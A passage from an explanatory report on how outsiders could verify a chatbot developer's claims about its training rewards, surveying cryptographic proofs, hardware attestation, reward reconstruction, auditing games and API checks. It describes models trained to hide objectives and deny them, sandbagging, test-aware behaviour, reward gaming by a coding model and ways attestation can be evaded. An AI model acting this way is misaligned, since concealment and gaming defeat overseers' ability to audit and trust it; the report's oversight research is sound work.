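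The other gap is that the proof begins after software has converted the text into numbers, so it doesn't show that the reward model scored the conversation in the log. A verifier would have to check the text-to-number step separately.

VRMaaS also covers only reward models that output a single number. Many graders are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a score, and proving each word takes time. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves at most 86 to 174 tokens per minute for models with 124 million to 270 million parameters, which are much smaller than a typical grader. They also list a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed, but if the figure is correct, it would be far more practical to prove language-model graders' scores.

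Liao and colleagues say they don't claim to prove that the reward model is "well trained, unbiased, or aligned". If the reward model had learned from its raters to favour persuasive replies, every proof of its scores would still be valid.

### Ratings signed by people

No program can reproduce human ratings. A verifier could ask a rater to confirm a rating, but doing so would reveal the conversation that the company wanted to keep private.

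Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026) that this conflict can't be avoided in general. They consider calculations that consult an outside source, such as a doctor, a laboratory test or a human judge. The company claims to have hidden data that the source would approve.

The argument compares an honest company with a dishonest one that makes up the source's answers. Both send the verifier the same messages. The verifier can tell them apart only by asking the source the right questions, and in the hardest cases those questions contain the hidden data. A protocol that reliably catches the dishonest company must therefore let the verifier learn the data. The result shows that no method can privately prove every such calculation, though some of them may still be provable privately.

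The problem disappears if the source signs its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. Chiesa and colleagues show that a company can then prove any such calculation in zero knowledge, and the verifier can check the proof quickly. Their result relies only on standard cryptographic assumptions, but it is theoretical, not a working system for training chatbots.

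In the chatbot company's case, each rater would sign the conversation and rating together. The company would then prove that every rating it used had a valid signature and that training on those ratings produced the reward model it had committed to. The verifier would not see the conversations or ratings. Unlike a hash, a signature would also show that the rating came from the holder of a particular key.

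Chiesa and colleagues note that everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. It therefore matters who holds the keys. Raters who work for an independent contractor could hold their own. But if the company's app signs each thumbs-up on behalf of its users, the company could sign ratings that nobody gave.

The company could also leave out genuine ratings. Suppose it collects 100,000 signed ratings and trains only on the 60,000 from people who changed their minds. Every signature would be valid, but the selection would reward opinion change. The contractor would have to publish a commitment to the complete set, and the company would have to prove that it used every rating or explain how it chose which ones to use.

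A signed rating does not show why the rater gave it. The contractor could also ask raters to sign a statement of their opinion before and after reading each reply. In principle, the company could then prove that ratings from raters who changed their minds were no higher than comparable ratings from other raters, without revealing any individual's views. This would be one of the few ways to give outsiders evidence about what was rewarded while keeping the data private. It would still depend on raters answering honestly and on someone deciding which ratings were comparable.

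### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that other software can't read or change, even if that software controls the rest of the machine. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it. The program can then hash its inputs and outputs, and the chip signs all the hashes with a secret key, producing an attestation. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's help and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

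*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) demonstrated an early version using a security chip found in most servers. It tied the training code and data to the resulting weights, but only for fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no third party had audited it.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, supports confidential data and large models. It uses Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs to attest to pretraining, fine-tuning and other operations on language models. Training datasets are often too large to fit in protected memory, and programs read them in random order. The system therefore hashes each item as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. This added less than 11% overhead to common operations, a small fraction of what a zero-knowledge proof adds.

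In the chatbot company's case, an attestation could identify the training program and the starting model by their hashes and record that running the program on that model produced the released weights. If the program also hashed the grader's instructions and every score, the attestation could cover these too. The company wouldn't need to show the public any of the files.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a simpler approach, in which developers sign a list of facts about each training run and tie it to the exact model file. The list covers the datasets, code, software versions, main settings, chips, and the run's start and end times. An automatic gate would check the signatures and could block or quarantine a model whose evidence was missing or wrong. The list has no separate entry for rewards, though a grader's code might appear among the training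 scripts.

Such signatures stop anyone from attaching a model's paperwork to a different file, but they don't show that the paperwork is true. If the chatbot company signed a list that omitted a grader, the signature would prove only that the company had made the list. Tan and colleagues present a plan without test results, and they say that checking files can't rule out hidden behaviour in the model.

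### What can change after the program starts

Chantasantitam and colleagues point out in a second paper that attestation normally captures only the protected environment's initial setup. This weakness matters for long training runs. Someone who exploits a flaw while the program is running could replace a model's weights after the chip has hashed them, without changing the attestation.

Suppose a training program starts with a grader that scores accuracy. Two hours later, it loads a different grader through a flaw in a software library, uses it for a hundred steps, and restores the first one. An outside attacker could do this, but so could a company that deliberately left the flaw in its own code.

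*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called EVOLVE. Before the program runs, a tool rewrites it so that the monitor checks attempts to write to memory or jump to another piece of code. A marker starts at 1 and changes to 0 if any attempt breaks the rules. The chip then signs the marker along with the inputs and outputs.

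The monitor made a decision tree take 1.07 times as long to answer a request, and a small neural network 2.13 times as long. Both are simple classifiers. The slowdown could be quite different for training a language model, because a training program writes to memory constantly and does most of its work on GPUs. EVOLVE also can't flag a change of grader that the declared program allows. If the code switches graders after two hours, the auditor has to find the switch by reading the code.

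In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. This processor could sign claims about how the company used the chip, including the training techniques involved. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

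Such devices could help with completeness, since they could support claims about everything a set of chips had ever done, such as that nobody used them to train a model above a certain size. A claim that nobody used them to reward opinion change would be much harder to support, because the processor would have to detect such a reward in any form. Petrie and colleagues discuss a similar negative claim, that a developer never trained a model to underperform on tests, and say it would be very difficult to verify while preserving privacy. A company could also train on chips without the device.

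The technology is still a proposal. Its supporters believe some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can enforce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

### Whom the verifier still has to trust

None of these methods removes trust altogether. Each replaces some of the trust in the company's word with trust in something else.

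| Evidence | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| June 2026 pretraining design | The same, plus the auditor's network device or the maker of an attested network card |
| Signed human ratings | The raters and whoever holds their keys |
| Signed pipeline claims | Whoever signed them |
| PAL\*M | Intel, NVIDIA and anyone with physical access to the machines |
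| EVOLVE | The makers of the chip and its firmware, and the monitor itself |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | The case, the second processor and the supply chain for both |

Physical access is the most awkward problem on the list. Engineers developed trusted execution environments largely to protect customers who rent computers from a cloud provider. But a large AI developer may own the machines and control the building, so the company being checked would have the best opportunity to tamper with them. Inspections or an independent data centre would reduce that risk. PAL\*M's security analysis leaves out physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between a processor and its memory or swapping a GPU. It also leaves out side channels, which can reveal a secret key through clues such as the time a calculation takes. With a stolen key, a company could sign an attestation for a run that never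 happened.

Physical access to the machine doesn't undermine a zero-knowledge proof, because owning the machine doesn't help anyone prove a false statement. For now, though, these proofs are too slow for most training. Hardware attestation is fast, but it requires trusting whoever makes and guards the hardware.

### Judging the program that ran

Even a perfect proof or attestation would establish only which program ran and on which data. If the committed grader gave extra credit whenever a user "comes round by the end", the proofs and signatures would still be valid.

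In PAL\*M, the verifier confirms that a model has some property by comparing the signed hashes with reference values from a trusted authority. For the chatbot company's claim, that authority would need a list of graders and reward models that don't reward opinion change. Compiling the list would require human judgement, because someone would have to examine each grader and reward model, using methods such as matched pairs of replies and comparisons of scores before and after a user's opinion changes.

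Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the training specification private, so the auditor sees only its hash and can't tell from it what the specification rewards. To have the rewards checked, the company would have to show someone at least the parts that concern them. It could show its graders, reward models and preference data to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only cryptographic commitments to those files. The auditor could then sign a verdict on those exact files, and the company could prove to everyone else that it had used them in training. If the auditor had overlooked a preference for persuasive replies in the reward model, the proofs would not reveal the mistake.

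## What the finished model reveals about its training

Inspecting rewards, replaying training and producing proofs all require the company's cooperation. If the company refuses, an outsider may still be able to question the chatbot and, if the company has published the weights, study them. Rewards shape how a model behaves, so its behaviour should contain some evidence of what they were.

### Working backwards from behaviour

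Reinforcement learning produces a behaviour from a reward the developer chooses, while in inverse reinforcement learning a researcher observes the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied this method, already common in robotics, to language models. They used RL to train two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they knew what a correct reconstruction should look like. They then fitted a scoring function that gave the models' outputs from after this training higher scores than those from before.

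The reconstructed reward correctly classified 84.15% of sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as "up to 85%". When the original RL had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

These figures measure how well the reconstructed reward recognises toxic text, and the researchers already knew that the training had targeted toxicity. For an unfamiliar model, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest. An auditor of the chatbot would therefore have to suspect a reward for persuasion before looking for one.

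Later methods reconstruct rewards more closely. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) mixed one reply from the trained model with several from the model before RL, and trained a network to pick it out. The network's scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher. When the researchers trained new models on the reconstructed reward, those models' answers won close to half of their comparisons with the original model's.

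That is a good result for someone who wants to understand or repair a model. But it also suggests that investigators may struggle to work out how a model was trained, because two different rewards had produced models that were almost impossible to tell apart.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose one company rewards its chatbot for accurate answers and another rewards its chatbot for answers the user agrees with. Suppose also that users agree only with answers that match their own.

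| Question | User's answer | Chatbot's answer | Reward for accuracy | Reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 5 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 × 5 | 60 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 × 6 | 112 | 102 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 × 6 | 112 | 112 | 0 | 1 |

If an auditor asks only questions that users get right, both chatbots will give the same answers, however many questions the auditor asks. The auditor needs questions like 17 × 6, where the user is wrong and the two rewards favour different answers.

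An auditor may not know which questions would distinguish between the possible rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues produced 60 reconstructions for their smaller model and compared eight that classified text about equally well. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave non-toxic text large rewards.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with this by estimating a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one, and narrowing the range as they collect more comparisons. Their method worked well for toxicity. For helpfulness, which is more subjective, it correctly identified the trained model's reply in only about 73% of pairs, and increasing the model's size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters barely improved this. Views on assisted dying are likely to be at least as hard to pin down as helpfulness.

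Some of the uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. The method in *IR³* assumes that RL changes the probability of each reply *y* to a prompt *x* as follows:

*P_after(y | x) = P_before(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)*.

*R* is the reward, *β* determines how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two replies to the same prompt, *Z* cancels out, which leaves

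*R(x, B) − R(x, A) = β × [ln(P_after(B)/P_before(B)) − ln(P_after(A)/P_before(A))]*.

An outsider who measured all four probabilities perfectly would learn only reply B's score minus reply A's, divided by an unknown *β*. If the company had added ten points to the score of every reply about the referendum, the finished model would have been the same.

The user's opinion doesn't appear in the formula. In the earlier example with invented percentages, the one-sided referendum reply earned an average reward of 0.66 and the balanced one 0.63, because the one-sided reply changed more users' minds. A second company with no users could have a grader that gives the two replies the same scores based only on their style. On average, both companies' rewards would push a model in the same direction by the same amount. Only the first company rewarded opinion change, but no test of the two finished models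 could reliably show which model it trained.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model, and say their method doesn't need to recover the exact reward used in training. The chatbot company's statement, however, is about that exact reward. All these methods also compare the model with an earlier version of itself, and a company that keeps its rewards secret may withhold that version too.

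### The 2025 hidden-objective exercise

Auditors can also search for a model's objective without trying to reconstruct a reward. In a 2025 blind test, researchers including Samuel Marks of Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, a form of reward hacking. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

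People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agents could chat with the model, examine its internal workings and search its training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

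In one example, an agent used interpretability tools, which examine the numbers inside a model, and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success. It also cautioned that it developed the agents on the same exercise it used to test them, so the success rates may not be representative.

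The training data was important to the agents' success, so the result doesn't show what an outsider with only the chatbot could find. An auditor who can search that data is already inspecting the company's records. The auditors also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a commercial chatbot doesn't know this and has to decide when to stop looking.

### Which tools worked in AuditBench

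*AuditBench* extends this kind of test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, trying to make them emotionally attached, and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

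An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows its success rate with some of the 13 combinations of tools.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Have another model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Have another model set up many conversations in which the target model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
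| Have another model write many first words for the target model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Read conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Alter the target model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent could also chat with the model in every case. The best tools used a second model to try many inputs at once. When the agent had to write those inputs itself, the same techniques worked no better than chatting. Access to the weights helped with some models, but no tool that used this access matched the best tools that didn't. Trying to make the models more honest hurt the agent's results because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

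Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and been trained less strongly against confessing. It identified 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a behaviour emerged more gradually during training.

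One successful technique, having the model write the user's side of a conversation, revealed what some of its training data looked like. A model with a behaviour called "Contextual Optimism" gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, but when the agent used this technique, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like the users in its training examples. This led the agent to the right answer in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

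An auditor could try the same technique on the chatbot. If the users it invented repeatedly said they had changed their vote, that would suggest its training included such conversations. It wouldn't show whether those conversations earned a higher reward.

### Testing whether particular data were used

A more direct approach, called membership inference, tests whether a model was trained on a particular piece of data. For ordinary text, the test checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, so there is no fixed text to check.

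Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, test the prompts instead. They give the model the same prompt many times before and after RL, and measure how much its accuracy and the probabilities of its answers change. Given one prompt used in training and one that wasn't, their method scores the used prompt higher about 80% of the time. It works less well for prompts the model could answer before RL, since those leave little for training to change.

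Tests like this are unreliable for a single prompt but can be convincing for a batch. Suppose a former employee leaks 100 prompts, and the auditor compares them with 100 similar prompts that the company can't have used. If the method correctly ranks 80% of pairs made up of one used and one unused prompt, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the group averages will be about 1.2 standard deviations apart. Chance would typically move that gap by only about 0.14 standard deviations, so the difference would be obvious. If the company had said that it trained on no such prompts, the auditor would have strong evidence against that claim.

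However, Liu and colleagues state that the task "does not directly extend to subjective preference-based alignment", because the auditor needs to check whether an answer is correct. An auditor cannot do this for a question such as how to vote on assisted dying, and rewards for changing users' opinions are most likely to arise from training on preferences.

They describe a separate test, called PREMIA, for preference data. It takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply and calculates

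*P_after(preferred)/P_before(preferred) − P_after(rejected)/P_before(rejected)*.

If training tripled the probability of the one-sided referendum reply and halved that of the balanced one, the score would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A high score suggests that the company trained on this pair, but training on many similar pairs could also produce a high score. The auditor would therefore need a comparison group again.

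The auditor also needs to have the pair already, for example from a leaked file, because membership tests can't find data that nobody outside the company has seen. Even proof that the pair was in the training data wouldn't show whether the one-sided reply had changed the rater's mind.

### Two mistaken conclusions

A persuasive chatbot was not necessarily rewarded for persuasion, because pretraining on human writing can also teach a model to persuade. *AuditBench* shows that models can learn some behaviours from descriptions of them. The researchers trained models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown a certain behaviour, such as flattery. This was enough to make the models show the behaviour themselves, before the researchers had given them any examples to imitate.

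Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what someone would say to a friend whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to honesty and kindness. They then trained two models, Qwen and Llama, on each of two sets of feedback using each of two methods. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. With either set of feedback, Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did.

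A chatbot's tendency to please users may therefore come from the model its developer started with. Rewards could still be the source, because both starting models had already been through post-training. An outsider would need to know what earlier developers had rewarded.

A chatbot that doesn't persuade anyone in tests may still have been rewarded for persuasion. The reward may have had little effect, or the model may have learned something that doesn't look like persuasion. Wang and colleagues point out that very different behaviours can earn the same score, so a model rewarded for changing minds might have learned to explain things clearly instead of pressuring people.

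The chatbot might also persuade only certain users. An auditor who had never claimed to work at Anthropic would have had little chance of noticing "Contextual Optimism". The model that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who rewarded it.

Finally, the chatbot may recognise that it is being tested. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily automated coding audits could be distinguished from real use. The audits' "realism win rate" was only 4.6%. Giving the auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code raised it to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic audits, so the lack of realism doesn't seem to have hidden much cheating in this case. A model that had learned to persuade users only when it isn't being tested would be harder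 to catch.

Deliberately performing worse in tests is called sandbagging, and it is hard to detect from the outside. Sheshadri and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that querying the models was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging. They add that auditing games reveal how auditing methods fail but can't provide quantitative guarantees, since theirs had only ten models and one team of auditors.

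Either result should change an auditor's mind only a little. Suppose, hypothetically, that the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that training rewarded opinion change, and that 90% of models trained with such a reward seem persuasive in tests, compared with 60% of models trained without one. If the chatbot seems persuasive, the probability rises to about 14%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 3%. But if some models hide their persuasiveness when tested, so that only 70% of those trained with the reward seem persuasive, an unpersuasive result lowers the probability only to about 8%.

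### Where testing the model helps

Tests are most useful when a company has made a claim specific enough for the model's behaviour to contradict. Suppose the chatbot company says that its RL stage used only maths problems and left political answers unchanged. An auditor with the checkpoints from before and after that stage could ask both about assisted dying. If the later one argued for voting yes far more often, the claim that political answers were unchanged would be false. The result wouldn't prove that the company had rewarded the model for changing users' opinions, but the company would have to explain it.

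Tests can also find serious problems that a model isn't hiding. Treutlein, Bowman and Bricken (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't wrongly flag two harmless ones. The three models hadn't been trained to hide their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about models that have. But a company that accidentally rewarded persuasion through user ratings would have had no reason to train its chatbot to hide that persuasion.

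An auditor can also use a suspicious result to decide where to look in the training records. If the chatbot pressed users to vote yes mainly when they mentioned a dying parent, the auditor could search the reward logs for similar conversations and compare the scores of replies that pressed the user with the scores of replies that didn't. They could then rescore some of these conversations with the user's final opinion reversed.

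## How later training and configuration change what was verified

An auditor who has searched the chatbot company's reward logs and tested the released model has checked only the version that existed at the time. Users talk to whichever version is running when they log in, which may be different. Persistence, the last of the four parts of the claim, holds only while users still have the version the auditor checked.

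### Who can change a model after release

| Change | Who can make it | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine updates and training on user feedback | The developer | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's computers | Deployers | Yes, or the deployer adds a small set of new weights |
| Further training of published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Yes |
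| System prompts, the standing instructions placed before every conversation | The developer and deployers | No |
| Stored memories of earlier conversations | Whoever runs the product, and the users themselves | No |
| Choosing among several drafted replies | Whoever runs the product | No |

Routine updates can come only hours apart. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer. The company releases a checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs its tests and releases the next checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, a month-long audit could describe a model more than 140 versions old. For Tab, a separate model that suggests code, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next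 training step.

Cursor also changed the rewards, to fix two problems. It had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. If an auditor had approved the reward code a week before these changes, the approval would have covered code that Cursor no longer used.

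Rewards like these could also favour changing users' opinions. One of Jackson and colleagues' measures of success is the share of edits that users keep, and a programmer who wrongly comes to believe that an edit works will probably keep it.

Cursor, which both develops and deploys models, says it built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Even a perfect audit of Moonshot's training would reveal nothing about the rewards Cursor used afterwards.

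The last three changes in the table do not change the model's weights. A deployer could add a system prompt telling the chatbot to argue for a yes vote. The chatbot might remember that a user's father is dying and mention him when the user asks about the referendum. The deployer could also select the most persuasive of 12 drafts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. None of this is training, so the company's statement would still be true, but users would be talking to a more persuasive chatbot than the one the auditor tested.

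### How much training it takes

A hundred training steps were enough to make small models highly persuasive to the simulated Old Bailey juror. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used even less training in an experiment on sales. Two models with about 8 billion parameters wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronic products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the winners. Training made one pass through the data with 16 examples per update, for a total of about 64 updates.

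The customers chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the original model's about 6 percentage points more often than chance, but Qwen barely improved. In a variant that also trained Llama to predict the customers' comments, human participants chose its descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

After training, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product also rose, from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama, although the models were told to be truthful. El and Zou describe Qwen's change as a 57% increase, which amounts to about five more misleading pitches per thousand. Similar training on election messages and social media posts usually increased disinformation, though Llama's social media posts contained less of it after training.

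Those changes appeared in the task the models had trained on, but fine-tuning can also affect behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on narrow, unsafe datasets began to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes in its review of this research that brief fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training.

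The review describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, even when developers train only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest LoRA add-on. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, while the layer's 16.8 million original weights stay fixed.

Other recent studies found the effect less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the improvement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it sensitive to small details of the training data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples initially seemed to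 fix a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Some of the disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites research in which the measured amount of misalignment changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers. A deployer's sales training therefore won't necessarily make a model behave worse in other areas, but nobody can assume that it affects only sales.

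Attempts to prevent misalignment can make it harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods that developers use. All three reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only in certain contexts, some of them harmless, so a quick test after fine-tuning could easily miss it.

### A verified chatbot that learns to sell insurance

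Suppose outsiders have confirmed the chatbot company's statement in full. An insurer then uses the company's API to fine-tune the chatbot on 1,000 conversations that ended with a customer buying home insurance. In 700 of them, the customer had already decided to buy, and in the other 300, the sales agent persuaded a doubtful customer.

The insurer chose those 300 conversations for the training data because doubtful customers changed their minds in them. By selecting conversations this way, the insurer rewarded opinion change, whether or not it meant to.

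| Evidence about the original chatbot | What it is worth after the insurer's training |
|---|---|
| The developer's documents | Still accurate about the developer's own training |
| The auditor's report on rewards | Still accurate about the stages the auditor examined |
| The published hash of the weights | Still matches the original file, but not a file that includes the insurer's changes |
| Proofs and attestations of the original training | Still valid, but only for the insurer's starting point |
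| Tests of the chatbot's behaviour | Out of date, so someone has to repeat them |

All of the evidence is still true. The insurer could truthfully advertise that it built its assistant on a chatbot whose developer never rewarded it for changing users' opinions, and many customers would take this to mean that the assistant had never received such rewards.

LoRA makes the mistake easier because the insurer's add-on would be a separate, much smaller file, and the original weights would still match their published hash. A verifier who checked only those weights would conclude that nothing had changed.

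### Tying evidence to exact files

A certificate containing the hash of a model's weights file applies only to that file. The automatic gate that Tan and colleagues propose could check whether a downloaded file is the certified one by comparing it with the hash in the developer's signed claims. For an add-on, the gate would have to check the weights file, the add-on file and how the software combines them.

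Harmless changes also alter the hash. Companies often store weights as shorter numbers to save memory, which changes the file without any further training. The developer could publish a hash for each converted version, and an auditor with the original weights could repeat the conversion to check that the hash matches.

Signed lineage extends this to models built on other models. The insurer would sign a record containing the original chatbot's hash, the hash of its add-on, the training data and the rule it used to select conversations. A verifier could then follow the records back to the original developer. But if the insurer described its data as "customer service conversations" and left out the selection rule, the record would be misleading even though the signature was valid.

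### Proving what a fine-tuning job did

A zero-knowledge proof can reduce the need to trust that record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents VFT, which is designed to prove that a model came from a particular starting model through a declared training procedure on a committed dataset. If the starting hash in the insurer's proof matched the final hash in the developer's, the two proofs would form a chain.

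At VFT's speed of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step, proving a 64-step run would take 18 to 33 minutes, though larger batches or a larger model could take much longer. Fine-tuning jobs are short enough that proving every step may be practical years before it is for pretraining.

VFT can also enforce limits on the data. Each example carries labels, such as its source or language, and the company proves that the number of examples with a given label stays within a limit in every pass through the data. A contract could set the limit at zero for conversations selected because they ended in a sale. The proof would show that the insurer used no examples with that label, but someone would still have to check that the insurer labelled the conversations honestly.

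Akgül and colleagues describe how to extend the system to preference training such as DPO. They also point out that a developer who later removes the influence of some data from a model must either update the proof or invalidate it. The same should apply when a deployer trains the model further.

vTune provides cheaper evidence but answers a narrower question. Zhang, Pal and colleagues, in *vTune*, wanted to help customers who pay for fine-tuning and worry that the provider will simply return the original model. The customer adds a small number of special examples to the training data, 0.5% of the total in the main experiments. Each has an unusual trigger phrase at the end of the prompt and an unlikely signature phrase at the start of the answer. After training, the customer sends about ten of these prompts to the model and looks for the signature.

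A model that hadn't trained on the examples would almost never produce the signature. If its chance of doing so were one in a billion per prompt, the chance of seeing it at least twice in ten independent attempts would be about

*45 × (10⁻⁹)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷*.

In the experiments, the probability of passing the test by luck was around 10⁻⁴⁰, and the special examples did not make the models worse at their tasks. The method added about 1% to the provider's work and also worked on closed models.

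An auditor could plant such examples in the dataset that the insurer declared and later confirm that the insurer's assistant had trained on it. But the test can't rule out other training, because the assistant could still produce the signature if the insurer had added 300 persuasive conversations or run a second job the following week. A missing signature isn't conclusive either, since the assistant may have trained on the examples without learning the phrase.

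### Checking the model behind an API

The insurer's customers never see any weights, so they can't compare hashes, but attested serving would let a chip do this for them. In the EVOLVE system, a customer or auditor sends a request, and the chip signs a report that ties together the request, the model that handled it and the reply. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed this partly for providers that run several models on one machine, where someone might secretly send requests to a smaller model. They measured the slowdown on simple classifiers, so it is unclear how much EVOLVE would slow down a chatbot.

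Attested serving could also cover system prompts and stored memories. Both enter the model as text at the start of the conversation, so the chip's report covers them if the chip hashes all the text that enters the model. An auditor could approve one system prompt and publish its hash for everyone to check. Memories are harder to approve because every user has different ones, but the auditor could examine the program that selects them.

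Without special hardware, outsiders can compare an API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for detecting providers that secretly replace a model in some of their replies. The test has to allow for honest providers running the same model with different software and settings. It stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 honest services the researchers checked. A few hundred requests, costing cents, were enough to detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time.

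*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies a stricter standard, counting any observable difference as a deviation, whether it comes from fine-tuning, an added prompt or weights stored at lower precision. It also makes its test requests look like ordinary ones, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise them and send them to the genuine model. Many honest products have a system prompt and would fail this test unless the auditor knew the declared prompt and gave it to the trusted copy too.

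For a closed model, only the developer and perhaps an auditor have a trusted copy. Both kinds of test also depend on the questions asked. If the insurer's training changed the model's answers only when customers mentioned a recent burglary, 300 questions about cooking might not reveal the change.

| Method | System prompts | Stored memories | Choice among drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
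| Signed lineage | Covered if the signer lists them | Rules for storing them, if listed | Covered if the signer lists it |
| VFT and vTune | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Attested serving | Covered if the chip hashes the full input | Covered on the same condition | Covered if it happens inside the attested program |
| Statistical tests | Detectable if they change the answers | Detectable only on accounts that have memories | Detectable if it changes the answers |

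Auditors usually test with new accounts, so memories are the easiest of these changes to overlook. An auditor could create accounts with realistic histories, but these would cover only a few of the things users might have told the chatbot.

### Certificates that lapse

The simplest rule would cancel a certificate whenever anything changed. A model updated every five hours could then need 1,752 new certificates a year, and no auditor could seriously review each one. A developer might also postpone a useful correction to avoid losing its certificate.

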